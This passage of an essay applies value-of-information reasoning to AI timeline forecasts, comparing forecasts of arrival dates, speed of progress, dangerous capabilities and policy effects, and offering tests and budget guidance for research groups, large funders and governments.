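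Only a host who has chosen the porch can still move the party on the day. A weather report that morning costs $1 and is right 90% of the time, and moving the tables costs $5. With the report, the porch is the best choice, worth about $73. The garden would be the better choice if there were no report, and a host who hadn't chosen the porch would get the report too late to use it. The porch and the report are therefore complements, since each is worth having only with the other.

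If the host could get the same report before committing, they would choose the garden or the living room, expect about $78, and never use the porch, so the report would be a substitute for flexibility. The sample fund's report on AI's arrival date is also a substitute, because the fund receives it before choosing a plan.

A forecast of how fast AI is improving can be a complement, because the fund would use it after choosing Flexible, to decide when to release its reserve. Suppose warnings come too late half the time, and a late warning halves Flexible's score for early arrival. Flexible's expected score is 50.1, so the fund chooses Build, which scores 51. Now suppose a better estimate of speed lets the fund set its triggers so that 90% of warnings come in time, with no extra false alarms. Flexible's expected score rises to 52.8, and it becomes the best plan. The next table compares the two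 kinds of forecast by the points each gains over the best plan the fund had before buying anything.

| Forecast | Forecast alone | Training alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival date, 90% accurate | 8.4 | 5.35 | 8.4 |
| Speed of progress | 1.8 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

Buying the speed forecast and the flexible plan together gains more than the sum of what each would gain alone. A fund without a flexible plan would gain nothing from knowing the speed, because it would have no trigger to set.

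Sarma and colleagues argue that better forecasting supports the adaptive strategy of an organisation that already relies on adaptive capacity. With good indicators, decision-makers know what to watch, and with better tests they can distinguish real progress from measurement error. This argument is persuasive for forecasts of speed and capability, but it doesn't justify spending more to refine an arrival date.

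Some spending also serves both forecasting and preparation. Government engineers who test AI models can estimate how fast the models are improving and can also help in a crisis. A government that budgets separately for monitoring and emergency staff may pay for two teams when one would be enough.

### Hedging and betting

Ord's advice, published by Forethought, is about the whole portfolio of work on AI. He recommends hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into that case than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. People who work on AI risk already hedge strongly, and he suspects some have gone further and are betting on early arrival, though he admits the full portfolio is hard to see.

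Ord also wants the portfolio to keep projects that take five years or more. A new book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within that time at about one in five. The risk of being late therefore reduces the book's expected value by about 20%. A loss of that size often doesn't change which project is best, since a person's best option may be several times better than the next. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be the best about half the time after they allowed for AI timelines.

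The gains from slow work can be very large. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 have joined. In the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines*, Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that people can gain about ten times as much influence by first building skills, organisations or movements. At that ratio, the slow route is better unless the chance of being too late is above 90%. Ord accepts one important adjustment in favour of quick work, because fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, so each contribution may count for more.

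The sample fund shows the difference between hedging and betting. If scores rise and fall in proportion to spending, moving a tenth of the money from Flexible to Sprint lowers the fund's score by 1.35 points on average but raises it by 1.5 points if AI arrives early. Some boards would accept that as insurance. Moving all the money lowers the score by 13.5 points on average and leaves the fund with only 20 points if AI arrives late. In either case, a fund that thinks work on early arrival is especially valuable should raise the score for that work, not the probability of early arrival. Raising both counts the same reason twice.

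People who would concentrate on early arrival have a reasonable case. The world of the next few years will resemble today's, so they can design work for particular companies, laws and AI systems. Early arrival is probably more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. A close deadline also helps people think concretely. They also argue that work aimed at early arrival stays useful if AI comes late, while slow projects may produce nothing if it comes early.

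That last claim matters most for the sample fund. Sprint would become the fund's best plan if it scored at least 51 points for both middle and late arrival, instead of 40 and 20. A team whose members gain skills they can use on later problems could realistically score that high, but a campaign built around one company's current model or one president's staff is less likely to. Forethought's estimates of how much good people can do at different dates also favour early arrival for experienced researchers but not for funders.

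In *Import AI 405*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the same choice in policy. Until then he had advocated measures he thought useful on any timeline, such as outside testing of AI models, better monitoring of the economy and stronger security at AI companies. He calls these "no regret" actions, but thinks they would almost certainly be insufficient if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027.

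Clark's examples show that work on early arrival can do harm if AI arrives late. Extreme security would make life unpleasant for a company's staff and slow its work, and companies might abandon it if the danger didn't come. Dramatic public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI might persuade officials to act, but if the misuse never happened, the officials would be harder to persuade the next time. A better forecast would therefore be useful before anyone took these steps.

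### Five tests for paying for a forecast

A forecast is worth roughly c × u × g, where c is the chance that it changes which action is best, u is the chance that the decision-maker then acts on it, and g is the gain from the better action. If c is 10% and u is 50%, a forecast that costs $1 million pays for itself only if g is at least $20 million. It also has to achieve more than the same $1 million would if spent on preparation. Five tests help an organisation judge whether a forecast is likely to meet both conditions.

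**The forecast could move the decision across a switching point**, the probability at which a different action becomes best. One commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* gave the example of an advocate deciding which US party to specialise in. If the critical decisions about AI come before January 2029, a Republican administration will make them, and after that the commenter gives each party about an even chance.

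Suppose an hour with Democrats achieves twice as much as an hour with Republicans, provided the party is in power when it matters. The advocate should then choose Republicans if the chance of early decisions is above one third. Kokotajlo's spring forecast implied a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current presidential term. In November, he and his colleagues gave 35–65% for nearly the same milestone before 2028. If the critical decisions come when AI reaches that level, the new forecast should change the advocate's choice.

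Many forecasts fail this test even though they concern something important. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a regulator decides whether to take extra computing power for safety from an AI company's customers or from its research on more capable models. The answer is the same whether the chance of catastrophe without extra safety work is 25% or 75%, and the length of the dangerous period matters little. The answer depends much more on how much computing power customers could use once the company finishes its capability research. A regulator who accepted the paper's model should pay for a forecast of customer demand before one of catastrophe.

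**The action takes longer than any likely warning.** Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years of legislative and administrative work to expand unemployment insurance and retraining. If AI displaced many workers suddenly, a government that waited to see it happen would act too late, so governments need some kind of forecast. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't meet this condition, because the company could withhold the model as soon as it had the safety test results and didn't need to predict them a year earlier.

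**The commitment is large and hard to reverse, and its right size depends on the forecast.** AI companies face this decision when they buy computing power. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that data centres take one to two years to build or reserve. Amodei was then expecting revenue of about $10 billion for 2026. If that grew tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in two years, but at fivefold growth it would reach only $250 billion. Amodei said a company that had committed $1 trillion would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion.

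A funder has little reason to study timelines before starting a small team that tests AI models, because the team is useful whenever AI arrives and the funder can expand or close it within a year.

**Research can reduce the uncertainty in time, at a reasonable cost.** How fast AI is getting better at choosing experiments meets this condition, because testing each new model on more problems would narrow the wide range of current estimates within months. The exact year when transformative AI will arrive does not meet it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

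Anthropic passes one test, because a reliable revenue forecast would be worth billions of dollars to it, but fails another, because Amodei didn't think anyone could rule out an error of a year. He therefore bought less computing power than the most optimistic forecast would justify, and accepted that the company might not be able to serve all its customers.

**A named decision-maker will use the result.** Research that Coefficient Giving commissions for its own grant decisions meets this condition, because the funder knows which grants depend on the answer. The yearly AI forecasting survey mostly doesn't meet it, since even Lifland doesn't expect its individual predictions to guide important decisions.

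Sarma and colleagues urge caution about this last test. AI has passed professional examinations and reached top scores on benchmarks that people expected to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They therefore doubt that officials should commit in advance to automatic responses, because people will dispute what a result means when it arrives. That is a good reason to let officials use judgement. But a decision-maker can still write down, before paying for a forecast, what result would change the plan, and shouldn't buy the forecast if they can't think of one.

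### Which forecasts do best

Whether an action is slow, large or hard to reverse does not depend on the kind of forecast, but the other tests help to separate four kinds of forecast about AI. The ratings of how much each kind can improve are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Subject of the forecast | Decisions it could change | Chance of improving it soon | Likely users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
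| Arrival date | How fast to spend, which career to choose | Low | Funders, individuals |
| Speed of progress | Where to set triggers, how long a response can take | High | AI companies, regulators |
| One dangerous capability | Which defence to build first | Medium | The agency or team responsible for that danger |
| Effect of a policy | Which policy to adopt | Low to medium | Governments, advocates |

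Arrival dates matter most to people choosing between quick and slow projects. A rough forecast is often enough for them, because they usually need to know only whether the chance of arrival within a few years is above some threshold. Many plans could change if the estimated chance of transformative AI within three years rose from 20% to 50%, but few would change if the median forecast moved from 2036 to 2038.

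Forecasts of the speed of AI progress do best overall. Forecasters can check them within months, and anyone who plans to act on a warning sign needs to know how much time they will have once it appears. The inputs to AI progress are also easier to track than where it will lead. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and predictions of specific dates as poor ones. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict AI's arrival. More computing power also doesn't guarantee more capable AI, so an organisation still has to measure what the models can do.

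Forecasts of a single dangerous capability are valuable when the defence is slow to build. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model that can help design a dangerous virus is a concern as soon as it exists, even before it is on sale. A health ministry that waits until then can still restrict the model, but it can't quickly build a vaccine factory. A forecast of this capability would be more useful to the ministry than a date for AGI, because the ministry could match it to a defence. But such forecasts can miss dangers that nobody thought to ask about. For example, forecasters expected quantum computers to threaten encryption and missed the threat from AI.

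In principle, forecasts of a policy's effects are the most useful of the four, since a government wants to know what its choices would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute makes conditional forecasts of this kind to identify promising policies. These forecasts are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened under the policies a government didn't adopt.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead. Suppose forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if governments pause AI development and 10% if they don't. The pause might still reduce the risk, because governments are more likely to pause after a frightening accident, and the 20% may mostly reflect the conditions that would lead to a pause. To estimate the policy's effect, forecasters have to compare a pause with no pause under the same conditions, for example by estimating the risk of each after the same accident.

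### A research group, a large funder and a government

Suppose a research group with ten staff and a budget of $2 million a year has one researcher spend a year on timelines, at a cost of $200,000. Using the same 10% and 50% as before, the group would need to gain at least $4 million from a changed decision to cover that cost, which is twice its annual budget. The group should normally read other people's forecasts instead, many of which are free. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, comes from a panel whose forecasts the institute publishes every month.

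The group can spend the researcher's year on useful work and review its projects once or twice a year. In those reviews, it should check only whether new forecasts have crossed the threshold for switching between its quick and slow projects. If its staff are experienced and can start at once, the group has a good case for giving extra weight to early arrival. The answer is different if the group specialises in measuring AI progress, because the gain then comes from decisions that other organisations make with its results.

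A large funder can justify buying forecasts much more easily. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. A $1 million forecast would cost 0.1% of a $1 billion annual budget. With the same 10% and 50% figures, it would pay for itself if the changed decision brought a gain equal to 2% of that budget.

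Even so, forecasting probably deserves only a small share of a large funder's budget. Cook estimates that knowing when AI will arrive would improve a funder's results by only about 10%, and that a slightly better forecast would add almost nothing. Once a few good forecasts exist, another is unlikely to change much, while a new research team can still work on a problem that nobody has covered. Perhaps 1% of the budget, or $10 million a year, would be a sensible upper limit until forecasters can show that they have improved more decisions. The funder should spend most of that money on measuring speed and on questions tied to particular grants.

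Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. If a funder can commit money that quickly without lowering its standards, it can leave more decisions until a warning comes and depends less on knowing a precise arrival date. The totals don't show whether its grantees can use the money as quickly. A funder should find that out before relying on a reserve, and doing so may be more useful than another timeline forecast.

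A government has the most to lose from being unprepared, but, as Brundage argued, it can take many of the necessary steps without knowing when AI will arrive. A difference of a year or two matters mainly because it could determine whether an agency has time to take those steps.

The harm a mistake would do should affect how much evidence a government requires. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building the means to test AI too early would do much less harm than facing a dangerous capability unprepared. They also present the opposing case that fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any spending, and that badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make.

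A government can accept both points by hiring engineers and securing access to models now, while asking for stronger evidence before it imposes rules that would be costly if AI arrived late. It should pay for its own measurements of speed and dangerous capabilities, since it can require companies to supply data that outside forecasters never see. It also has good reason to commission forecasts of its policies' effects. It can rely on public forecasts for arrival dates.

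Slow programmes need a different approach. A finance ministry could draft a law now that expands unemployment insurance automatically if job losses pass a set level. It can do this without knowing what year AI will start replacing workers on a large scale, but it needs to know how quickly the losses could grow, because that determines how much money the scheme must be able to pay out in its first few months.
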